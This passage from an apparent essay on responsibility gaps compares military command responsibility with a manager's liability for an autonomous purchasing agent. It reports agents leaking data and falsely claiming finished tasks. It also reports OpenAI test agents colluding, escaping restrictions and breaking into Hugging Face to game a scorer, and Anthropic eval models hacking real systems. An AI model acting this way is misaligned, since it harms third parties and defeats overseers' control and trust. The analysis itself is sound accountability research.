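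### A general who failed to control his troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops. They listed 123 acts by those troops, including a campaign in Batangas province in which soldiers allegedly mistreated and killed more than 25,000 unarmed men, women and children, but did not allege that Yamashita had ordered or taken part in any of them. A military commission convicted him, and the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in *In re Yamashita* (1946).

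Chief Justice Stone held that an army commander must take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to stop his troops from committing war crimes. Otherwise, he reasoned, the law of war could hardly protect civilians from an invading army. He added that nobody claimed the commission had punished Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control.

Justice Murphy dissented. He wrote that American forces had spent months destroying Yamashita's communications and his control over his army, and had then convicted him of commanding it badly. According to another opinion in the case, which PHDN reproduces, it was impossible to tell whether the commission had convicted him of knowingly letting his troops commit crimes or only of negligently failing to find out. Yamashita was executed in February 1946, and critics still object to the lack of evidence and to the idea that he "should have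 known", according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*.

Murphy's objection has some force for an officer whose enemy has cut his lines of communication. It has much less for someone who deploys a machine he could never have controlled, because he chose to be in that position. If the duty covers only measures within a person's power, those measures must include not deploying the machine. Otherwise, an owner would have to do less about a machine that was harder to control.

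### Knowing, and failing to act

Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* gives the doctrine a more exact form. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes that forces under his effective control commit because he failed to control them properly, if:

1. he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or about to; and
2. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.

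Spadaro explains that effective control means the material ability to do these things. Judges consider factors such as whether the commander could give orders and have them obeyed, discipline or remove people, and send units into an area or pull them out. He does not have to take every measure theoretically available. So if an officer trains his men properly, hears nothing alarming and hands over the culprits when a massacre comes to light, he has not committed a crime, even though his men have.

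Article 28 makes it harder to hold civilian superiors responsible than to hold military commanders responsible. A civilian superior is responsible only if she knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and only if the crimes concerned activities within her effective responsibility and control. In Danaher's summary of Jain, negligence is enough to make a military commander responsible, but a civilian one must have been reckless.

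Suppose that in March the firm's purchasing agent tried a dozen passwords on one supplier's website, and in June it broke into another supplier's price system. The agent's log recorded the March attempts, but no one at the firm opened it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers only the gravest crimes, such as genocide and war crimes, so a prosecutor could not use it here, but its tests can be applied by analogy. An officer in the manager's place might be held responsible because he should have known what was in the log. The manager would not be, because the test for civilians requires that she consciously disregarded the information, and she never read it.

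The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used another test. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a commander who had sufficiently alarming information had to investigate, but he was not liable for negligently failing to obtain such information. Under this test, it is unclear whether a firm with an unread log on its own computer has the information or has failed to obtain it.

The law of command therefore demands less of a civilian superior than of an officer, even when both supervise human beings. That counts against treating the manager as the equivalent of a military commander. This legal difference does not settle what she owes morally, and even an officer's responsibility goes beyond criminal guilt. *Duty of Commanders*, a page from a guide to humanitarian law, notes that a commander can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime.

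### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility was designed for human subordinates, and Human Rights Watch lists four obstacles to applying it to weapons that choose their own targets. A robot cannot form a criminal intention, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent. The commander may have no warning of what it is about to do. He cannot punish it, and he may be unable to stop it if it acts too fast or loses contact. Finally, he may lack effective control over it.

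Spadaro regards the missing crime as decisive. A superior's responsibility derives from the guilt of a subordinate, so a subordinate must have committed a complete crime and the superior must have been able to punish him. The same problem can arise when the subordinate is a human operator. If the weapon's autonomy means that the operator never intended the killing, he is not guilty of it, and neither is his commander.

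Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias disagree. They think it is enough that the machine performs the forbidden act, because a superior can already be responsible for failing to stop a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptions, whereas a machine never has the required state of mind. Her reading seems safer in a criminal court, where a doubtful extension of the law could send someone to prison. Morally, Buchan and Tsagourias have the stronger argument. An officer who knows that a deranged soldier is about to fire on a crowd and does nothing is no less at fault because the soldier is innocent.

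Criminal law can also hold a person responsible for a crime carried out through someone innocent. Danaher describes a woman, Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and tells her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the law treats Grace as the killer. The same doctrine could apply to someone who acts through a machine, but only if that person intended the harm or knew that it would happen. It would cover a manager who used her agent to burgle a supplier, where her responsibility was already clear, but not one whose agent did so when she only wanted cheaper paper.

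Treating an autonomous weapon as an ordinary weapon rather than as a soldier does not help a prosecutor much either. Human Rights Watch argues that a person who deploys an autonomous weapon is directly guilty of its unlawful attacks only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime. If that is right, a commander who did not foresee the attack is not guilty as the weapon's superior or as its user.

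Spadaro argues that the doctrine still gives commanders duties towards the people who operate the weapon. A commander should make sure that they understand how it works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off. He can restrict where and when they use it, and he should obtain reports on its attacks. The first unlawful attack may be no one's crime, but it puts everyone concerned on notice. To avoid responsibility for the next one, the commander may have to withdraw the system until someone has reprogrammed it.

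It is unclear how far such notice extends. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make, and whether a robot that mistook a civilian for a soldier would warn of other kinds of error. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how such systems will behave, which makes it hard to say what they should have known.

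### Governments and their critics

The British government told the United Nations Secretary-General that "there is no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) to autonomy in weapons, because existing rules already govern how states develop, buy and use weapons of any kind. Oimann reports that the United States, Russia and Israel also consider existing law sufficient, while a campaign of non-governmental organisations and some thirty countries want a ban. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban and gives the lack of accountability as a reason.

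The British and Human Rights Watch claims can both be true. The rules of war may apply to every use of an autonomous weapon, so that a state breaks them if its drone attacks surrendering soldiers, and it may still be impossible to convict anyone for the attack. The British claim is about which law applies, while the Human Rights Watch claim is about whether a particular person can be punished. Neither quite addresses the philosophers' question of whether anyone deserves blame.

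Human Rights Watch makes its case easier by defining its subject to exclude any weapon whose targets a human can effectively review and veto. The commander's ignorance of the next target is therefore partly built into the definition. Its doubts are also mainly about crimes. The people who plan an attack have a separate duty to take precautions for civilians, and Spadaro notes that a state can be responsible for a breach of that duty even though the breach is not itself an international crime.

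The British statement appears in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training tool made with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl. The tool uses the philosopher Deane Baker's comparison of an autonomous weapon to a dog whose owner is accountable for it even if it attacks unexpectedly. This is stricter than Köhler's version, which treats some bites as accidents. The tool also gives the example of a woman who looks after a neighbour's dog with only a note about its meals and favourite toy. She is accountable for what the dog does, but the neighbour shares the accountability if he failed to mention that it dislikes postmen.

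The comparison with a borrowed dog fits the manager better than the officer, because she is using something that belongs to someone else and has a short note to go on. According to the tool, accountability for dogs is never in doubt, but it also gives project teams a list of questions for mitigating the responsibility gap, including what to do when accountability is unclear. An official who was sure that the comparison settled who is accountable would not need these questions.

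### The two settings side by side

The table compares an officer who has an autonomous drone with the manager of the purchasing agent. It describes what an army is supposed to provide, which may differ from what a particular officer gets.

| Feature | Officer with a drone | Manager with a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Officers at each level can give orders and withdraw the weapon | She can switch the agent off, but its developer takes no orders from her |
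| Training and doctrine | Operators learn how the weapon works and fails | She has whatever instructions the seller wrote |
| Mission | Kinds of target, an area and a period | A goal, pursued with whatever access she gave |
| Domain | Often a zone that the army watches or closes | Other companies' systems, which other customers' agents also use |
| Who bears the risk | Enemy soldiers, who can expect attack, and civilians, who did not agree to it | Suppliers, who agreed to trade but not to a break-in |
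| Harm to bystanders | Lawful if it is not excessive beside the expected military advantage | No saving makes a break-in lawful |
| Records | The army holds them | The firm and the developer hold them, and a court can usually demand them |
| Remedies for victims | Immunity blocks many claims | The supplier can sue, though it may lose |

In most of the upper rows, the officer is easier to hold responsible than the person deploying an agent. Armies do not achieve this simply by giving one person more control. Oimann describes a study by Merel Ekelhof of an F-16 mission with satellite-guided bombs, in which the pilot does surprisingly little. Other people plan the mission in detail and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the right area, enters the coordinates and presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself to the target. An investigator asking why the bomb fell where it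 did could question the people responsible for each stage.

The purchasing agent's stages belong to different companies. Spadaro cites Peter Asaro's point that an officer who delegates his authority to use force keeps a duty to oversee the person he delegates it to. The manager has no such authority over the developer. If she wants the agent changed, she can complain or buy a different one, whereas an officer can ask for a weapon to be reprogrammed, and an army may be able to insist.

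The officer's advantage in knowledge over the manager is easy to exaggerate. Oimann notes that a commander trains his soldiers but not the software, whose behaviour depends largely on people far from the battlefield. In some ways the officer depends on the maker as much as the manager does. But an army, unlike the manager, can test the weapon before buying it, train its operators, and tell other units when the weapon fails in one.

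Armies also find it easier to limit where a machine works. Oimann's example is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea uses in the demilitarised zone. It can detect and shoot people, but it covers one fixed zone, where its task is to stop whatever enters. It has caused less concern than a drone that hunts for targets over a town. A purchasing agent confined to approved catalogues would be its civilian equivalent. The 10% agent is more like the drone, but it works in places that belong to other people and are full of other firms' machines.

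### Where civilians have more to answer for

The rows about harm and redress support the opposite conclusion. The law of war lets an attacker kill civilians he does not target if the deaths he expects are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. An officer can order the bombing of an ammunition store, knowing that it will probably kill people in the house next door, without breaking the law.

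The manager has no comparable permission. The law lets firms impose some risks on other people, such as the risk of accidents with delivery vans. But a firm may not enter a supplier's private system just because it expects to save more than the supplier will lose. Most of the agent's possible outcomes are harmless, but nearly all the harmful ones are plainly wrongs, whatever the firm gains from them.

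This affects what a victim can show. Human Rights Watch observes that civilian deaths caused by a robot do not prove that it was defective, because it may have acted within the law of war. If an agent breaks into a supplier's price system while making a purchase, the supplier can show that something went wrong, though not whose fault it was, because no lawful purchase involves breaking in.

Consent does not neatly divide the two settings. The common claim that soldiers accept the risk of attack is doubtful for conscripts, and it no longer matters once a soldier has surrendered. The victims in Sparrow's example had given up fighting, so they had no more agreed to the bombing than a civilian would have. The supplier is somewhat like a soldier who is still fighting, because by doing business with the firm it accepted some risks, such as hard bargaining and perhaps a few late payments, but it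 did not accept the risk of a break-in.

The contrast is sharpest when victims ask for money. Human Rights Watch examined the law of the United States, a country generally friendly to lawsuits, and called immunity there an almost insurmountable hurdle. As it described the law in 2015, no one could sue the military over three kinds of matter:

- its policy decisions, which would probably include the choice of a weapon;
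- combat activities in wartime;
- acts in a foreign country.

Contractors were also protected. A company was immune if it designed a weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military, and it was immune from claims about acts in wartime. Each of these rules would probably obstruct a claim by the family of one of the surrendering soldiers. International criminal courts could not try the manufacturer either, because they try only individual people.

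None of this protects the forty-person firm. Its decision to buy the agent is not state policy, it was not fighting a war, and the supplier can sue the company without first identifying a guilty person inside it. Someone concerned mainly with compensation should therefore worry more about the drone than about the purchasing agent.

The supplier may still lose its case. Human Rights Watch also describes the obstacles a victim would face without any immunity, and many of them apply to software in general. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and this kind requires experts. Defects in complicated software are hard to prove. A new product may have no established alternative to compare it with, and a warning is of limited use when everyone knows the product is dangerous but no one can predict what it will do. A supplier that has lost $1 million can probably pay for an expert, but one that has lost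 $3,000 probably cannot.

Human Rights Watch objects, much as Oimann did, that compensation without fault punishes no one. But the supplier mainly wants its money and an explanation, so a war crimes trial would be the wrong remedy.

Records are in some respects easier to obtain in civil cases. Prosecutors who want to prove what a commander knew typically need the commander's own state to release internal military evidence, which it may have strong reasons to withhold. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge can usually order the firm to hand over the agent's log. But someone must have kept the log, and the manager may not know it exists.

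### Premises that need an army

The idea that responsibility flows up a chain of command depends most heavily on the military setting. It requires a superior who can direct, inspect and withdraw what is below her, and an organisation that tells her when something has gone wrong. A manager who deploys an AI agent can withdraw it, but she has only limited ability to direct or inspect it and limited means of learning when it has gone wrong. Himmelreich's test for control does not mention rank, so it applies to her without change. But the military setting also involved a short list of grave outcomes, which is why control over the risk was enough to make a commander responsible.

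Smith's observation that people already tolerate unaccountable deaths also depends on the setting of war. The British position that there is no gap in humanitarian law has a narrower basis than it seems to, because it relies on rules that states wrote for armed conflict in general and on the training tool's instruction that project teams give every part of a system an owner. A firm that buys a purchasing agent has no obligation to draw up such a list of owners.

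The claim that a machine is a tool also applies outside the military, as does, as we saw, Simpson and Müller's argument about reliability. Kiener's lorry driver was a civilian, so the duty to answer for harm even when not at fault fits managers, if anything, better than generals.

Part of the case for a responsibility gap is also specific to war. Autonomous weapons might leave no one to answer in court partly because of immunity from lawsuits, secret evidence and the difficulty of proving a war crime. An argument that relied only on these obstacles would hardly apply to the price system. Matthias's argument does not rely on them. His lift maker and executive were civilians who could have faced each other in an ordinary court, and he still thought it unjust to blame the maker.

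Spadaro's rule about notice is the part of military law that a firm could adopt most easily. After the first malfunction, whoever can stop the machine must do so or answer for the next one. In an army, a report of that malfunction only has to go up one chain of command. But a developer may sell the same purchasing agent to thousands of firms, and the first break-in will probably happen to a supplier that our manager has never heard of. The developer may learn of it within days, but the manager will find out only if the developer tells her.

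## Does a deployer own whatever an open-ended agent does?

If the manager is responsible for everything her agent does, it may not matter whether the developer warned her. Three rules could decide which of the agent's acts a deployer owns, in the sense of being responsible for them as if she had done them herself:

- Full ownership: she owns every act of the agent while it works for her.
- Authority: she owns only the acts that fall within the authority she gave it.
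- Foreseeable kind: she owns a harm only if she could reasonably have expected a harm of that kind.

A rule can be right about answerability and wrong about blame.

### Owning every act

Under full ownership, the supplier only has to find out whose agent broke in, which helps because an outsider cannot see what the manager told the agent or which limits she set. The rule also seems fair. If the agent had saved 10% by a clever and lawful method that nobody at the firm had thought of, the firm would have kept the money and the manager would probably have taken credit. Someone who accepts the benefits of an agent's unexpected actions has a weak case for refusing responsibility when those actions go wrong.

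The argument from credit supports financial liability better than it supports blame. It is reasonable to expect a firm that keeps the gains to bear some of the losses. But the manager did not deserve praise for a method she never thought of, so by the same reasoning she does not deserve blame for a break-in she never thought of.

Suppose the developer installs a faulty update overnight, and the agent breaks in before anyone arrives at the office. Full ownership treats the manager like one who had read and ignored three warnings. That is absurd as a rule about blame but sensible enough as a rule about answerability, since the supplier can ask her for an explanation and she can reply that the developer changed the agent before she arrived.

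Even as a rule about answerability, full ownership needs a limit. If the agent orders paper and the delivery van hits a cyclist, the manager is answerable for the order but surely not for the accident. Kiener's account sets a limit by making people answerable only for harms they had a duty to guard against.

### Staying within authority

"Authority" can mean several things. If it means access, the authority rule gives the same answers as full ownership, though it looks more moderate. On that reading, the agent had authority to do whatever its accounts and tools allowed. It reached the price system through its browser, so the manager owns the break-in, along with nearly everything else the agent could have done.

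If authority covers only what the firm was entitled to permit, the firm could not have authorised the break-in, because it had no right to access the supplier's system. But on that definition, even a manager who ordered the break-in would not be responsible for it.

On the most natural reading, an agent has authority to do what a sensible listener would take its instructions to allow. A sensible listener would not take "Cut purchasing costs by 10%" to allow a break-in, so on this reading the manager does not own the break-in. That seems right when the buyer is human, because he owns it himself, but it is less satisfying when the buyer is an AI agent. This reading also gives managers a reason to be vague, since one who cares only about results can name a target, say nothing about methods and disown whatever follows.

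People do take advantage of vagueness of this sort, at least in the laboratory. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls that only they could see, and paid them 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The share who were honest depended heavily on the method:

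| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| They chose example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine used it, and their honesty fell in almost the same way.

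For the dial figure, Köbis and colleagues counted only the setting at the accurate end as honest, so even someone who moved the dial only one notch towards profit counted as a cheat. Their main findings also held when they analysed the reported numbers.

When 390 other people wrote instructions in their own words, only about a quarter classified their own instructions as asking for cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. The employee's instruction falls between these two set-ups, because he wrote it in words but stated only a goal. He also compares favourably with the people who used the dial, because they knew that the machine could raise their profit only by misreporting the dice, whereas he had no particular misconduct in mind. The experiments therefore show that vague goals can hide bad intentions, but not that everyone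 who sets a vague goal has them.

They also show that a deployer who replaces a person with a machine loses someone who might refuse a dishonest instruction. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, reports that human agents complied with 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and the language model GPT-4 with 93%. In a similar game about paying tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Models newer than those in the study may refuse more often.

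A firm might add "obey the law" to every instruction so that its instructions can't be called vague. Under the authority rule, this would put every illegal act outside the agent's authority and so clear the manager, but it would probably do little to prevent a break-in. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was an explicit ban on cheating in the particular task, written into the user's own instructions.

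### Agents that obey strangers

The authority rule has a further problem when the agent takes orders from people who have no authority over it. In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with long-term memory, an email account, a chat server and few limits on the commands it could run. Each had an owner who had set it up, but most of the researchers who tested it were not its owner.

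The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from strangers. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to give a stranger a Social Security number but, when asked for the email that contained it, sent the whole message, including a bank account number. The agents also refused to forge a sender's address, alter the owner's stored emails or post a message designed to make other agents leak data. One agent warned another that the same researcher was probing them both, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

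These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, and the owners had given the agents unusually wide powers. Most of the agents' actions began with a request from a person. The agents could also act unprompted but rarely did, which surprised the researchers, though faulty scheduling software may partly explain this.

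Someone asked for most of these harms, and it is natural to blame that person first. But if the owner is responsible only for what he authorised, he isn't responsible when his agent hands out other people's emails without his authorisation. The people who wrote to him might reasonably disagree, since he let anyone talk to an agent that had access to their emails.

*Agents of Chaos* also casts doubt on how much owners can know about what their agents do. The agent that deleted its mail set-up to protect a stranger's secret reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in his account with the mail provider. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A manager who reads only her agent's summaries may therefore wrongly believe that it has behaved well. This matters if she is responsible only for what she could have expected.

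### How to describe the harm

The rule about foreseeable kinds avoids several of these difficulties. It clears the manager whose developer changed the agent overnight, and it does not clear the owner who left his agent open to strangers. But it depends on what counts as a kind of harm. Each of these statements describes the same event:

1. The agent does something harmful.
2. The agent enters someone else's computer system without permission.
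3. The agent, told to save money, enters a supplier's private price system.
4. The agent enters this supplier's price system in June and causes a loss of $1 million.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent might do something harmful, but not the date, the supplier and the sum. The supplier will call the harm unauthorised access, which everybody knows agents can commit, and the firm will call it a bizarre event that no one could have predicted. Both descriptions are true. Himmelreich's test for control raised the same difficulty about which outcome the manager controlled.

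One way to choose a description is to ask which one would have led a careful person to act differently. "Something harmful" is too broad, because the only precaution it suggests is not to use the agent. A description that includes the date and the supplier's name is too narrow, because nobody could have known them in advance. "Enters someone else's system without permission" suggests obvious precautions, such as blocking new logins or requiring an employee to approve them. If the manager could have foreseen the harm under that description, failing to foresee the rest does not excuse her, just as a driver who speeds through a village is not excused by failing to foresee whom he would hit.

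This test gives different answers for different parties, because a description that would have helped the developer may have meant nothing to the manager. It also does not account for the size of the loss. If the manager could have foreseen a loss of only a few hundred dollars from an agent looking at prices it had no right to see, a loss of $1 million would leave what Da Silva calls a partial gap.

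### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents behind the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

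Foreseeability depends on who at OpenAI knew what, and when. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report published the same day, 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet against their restrictions | One internal team saw an agent doing both |
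| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | Leaders of the response did not grasp what the agents' messages meant |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Staff had repaired the service and restricted what agents could ask of it |
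| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown party the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems | Investigators linked the two events and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

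The authority rule would excuse OpenAI, because the company told the agents to attack test software, not Hugging Face. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning, and some agents declined to take part on ethical grounds. Hardly anyone would accept that OpenAI does not own the attack just because its agents exceeded their instructions, so the case counts heavily against the authority rule.

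The staff's response shows that the description problem matters in practice. On 5 July, they seem to have understood the incident as the compromise of one internal service, and they repaired that service. If they had described it as agents ignoring the limits of their test and working together, the natural response would have been to stop testing until they understood why. The agents were back on the internet one day after the tests resumed.

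OpenAI also made earlier choices that increased the risk. Its test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. The company had a system that reads models' recorded reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It now estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Training may have contributed too, since it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended.

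On this account, it is hard to say that everyone took care, but also difficult to name who didn't. The team that saw the messages in May may not have known of the alert in June. The on-call staff in June had to judge a single incident, and the leaders in July apparently lacked the earlier team's knowledge. A company's staff can together know enough to foresee a harm even when no one person does. Here, the warning did not reach the people who needed it, even though they worked at the same company.

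OpenAI accepted some responsibility. Its summary says that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says only that they "could have" done so, which stops short of admitting a failure. Neither document names anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, but no one had alleged any, and its absence would not rule out carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI.

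Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not look at how OpenAI investigated the incident, so its work supports the account of what the agents did but not of which employees knew about it.

### Three organisations that did not know

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

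The models had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in July. In one incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and it then got into the infrastructure of a security company it had never set out to attack.

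The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

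Under the authority rule, Anthropic looks more responsible than OpenAI. It told its models to break into a company, gave them no limits on where to look, and wrote afterwards that attacking an external system was in line with their task. OpenAI's agents had clearly departed from their task. But people at OpenAI had seen several warnings, while no one at Anthropic knew that the models could reach the internet. The rule gets responsibility backwards because it holds Anthropic responsible and excuses OpenAI, which had the warnings.

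The rule about foreseeable kinds works better, but this case involves a different sort of ignorance. Anthropic did not need to predict any strange behaviour by its models, because it had asked them to break into things. It was mistaken about an ordinary fact, whether a machine was connected to the internet. People are usually to blame for such ignorance if they should have checked, and Anthropic accepts that testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs could have revealed the problem sooner. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee because somebody else got the chart wrong is in a similar position, since checking the chart was part of the job.

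Anthropic also avoided shifting the blame to its partner. It says that both companies could have prevented the incidents, but that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This comes close to the responsibility that Kiener thinks people can choose to take on. The words "as if" leave open whether Anthropic was to blame, and the statement is more about what Anthropic will do next than about what it owes the three organisations. Irregular is conducting its own investigation.

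Anthropic started its review on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not looked, they might never have known there was anyone to ask for an explanation. Full ownership helps victims only if someone keeps records that connect an agent to its deployer and someone reads them.

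These incidents do not show how often an agent that buys paper would break into a supplier's system. The agents were doing hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software of its ordinary product could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. In both cases, the developer was also the deployer, although Irregular supplied Anthropic's test environment, so the incidents do show that a company with both knowledge and control can still fail to foresee the harm. A manager who has only part of each is worse placed to foresee it.

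### Whether each incident makes the next one foreseeable

One might hope that responsibility gaps will shrink as such reports accumulate, since a harm that no one could have foreseen in 2025 might be one that everyone should expect in 2027. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk "is no longer hypothetical". Axios reports that Meta has since said its models also hacked real systems during testing.

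Before July 2026, a deployer had a better excuse for being surprised. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, is by one of the investigators who worked on the METR report. If the attack surprised someone who studies these systems for a living, it would be harsh to say a forty-person firm should have expected anything like it in June.

Publication also helps firms that run too few jobs to learn from their own experience. Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If an agent broke in at that rate, independently on each job, a firm that ran 1,000 jobs would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. The true rate for purchasing is unknown, but the same reasoning applies to any rare harm.

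How much a report gives notice of depends on how one describes the incident. A report that an agent hacked a website during a hacking test might give notice about hacking tests, about agents that can reach the internet, or about agents in general. Human Rights Watch raised the same question about robots that mistake civilians for soldiers. By the test of useful precautions, the Hugging Face attack gives the manager some notice, because it suggests that an agent stuck on a hard task may look for help in systems it has no right to enter. She can limit her agent's logins and tell it to stop and report when it cannot meet its target. But the attack gives her no notice of other kinds of harm, such as an agent slowly driving a small supplier out of business by renegotiating its contract every week. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

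Even when someone foresees a harm, there may be no one to blame for it. Once incident reports are published, the manager can no longer say that she had no idea, but she can still say that she knew the risk, took the recommended precautions and judged the remaining risk worth taking. Simpson and Müller's bridge engineer has the same defence.

Taken far enough, the process could also make the rule about foreseeable kinds of harm useless. Suppose that by 2030 researchers have documented 400 sorts of harm by agents, and every seller lists them all in its terms of use. Every harm is then foreseeable, and the rule has the same result as full ownership, even for a manager who could not have guarded against most of the list. The leaflet in a box of tablets has a similar problem, since it lists a side effect that matters among sixty that almost nobody gets. A fair version of the rule would have to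 depend on which harms the manager had reason to take seriously, given what her own agent does and can reach.

A company that reviews its records and publishes what it finds also gives its critics evidence that it should have known better the next time, while a company that never looks can keep saying it was surprised. METR says it was aware, while writing its report, that the report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate. The rule about foreseeable kinds works only if it covers what a deployer would have found by looking. For the manager, looking means at least opening the log that recorded her agent's failed passwords in March.

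## Who answered for the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

The manager had three months to read the log before her agent broke into the price system, but some software causes harm too fast for anyone to supervise it. The closest civilian precedents for such harm are two accidents on American markets, where trading firms have long let programs buy and sell for them. The Flash Crash of 2010 involved the programs of many firms, while the accident at Knight Capital in 2012 began with a mistake inside that firm.

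### How a sale became a crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no economic news could explain the swing.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is a report by the staffs of the two US regulators that oversee the markets involved, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves expressed no view on it. According to the report, share indices had already fallen by more than 4% that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company was protecting itself against a fall in shares it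 owned, and the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs did not name the seller, but Reuters' *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed, using the futures exchange's internal documents.

The staffs pointed out that a customer with a large order chooses how much human judgement to involve. It can hire an intermediary, enter the orders by hand or use a program. This seller used a program and set it to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

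If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if 40,000 did, 3,600. This makes sense as long as heavy trading means many people want to buy. That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell quickly and avoid holding much for long. When they could not find enough other buyers, they sold the contracts to one another. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, gives the staffs' figures for one 14-second burst, in which these firms traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that burst alone would call for another 2,430 sales, although the firms had shown that they wanted almost none.

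In the steepest part of the fall, according to the staffs' account quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the E-mini's price dropped by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, nearly half its order. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from about $6 billion to $58 million. The fall spread to shares because arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between linked markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares. Some shares then ran out of serious buyers. According to Daly's *The Telltale Trade*, about 300 securities traded at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices so far from the market that nobody expects to trade at them.

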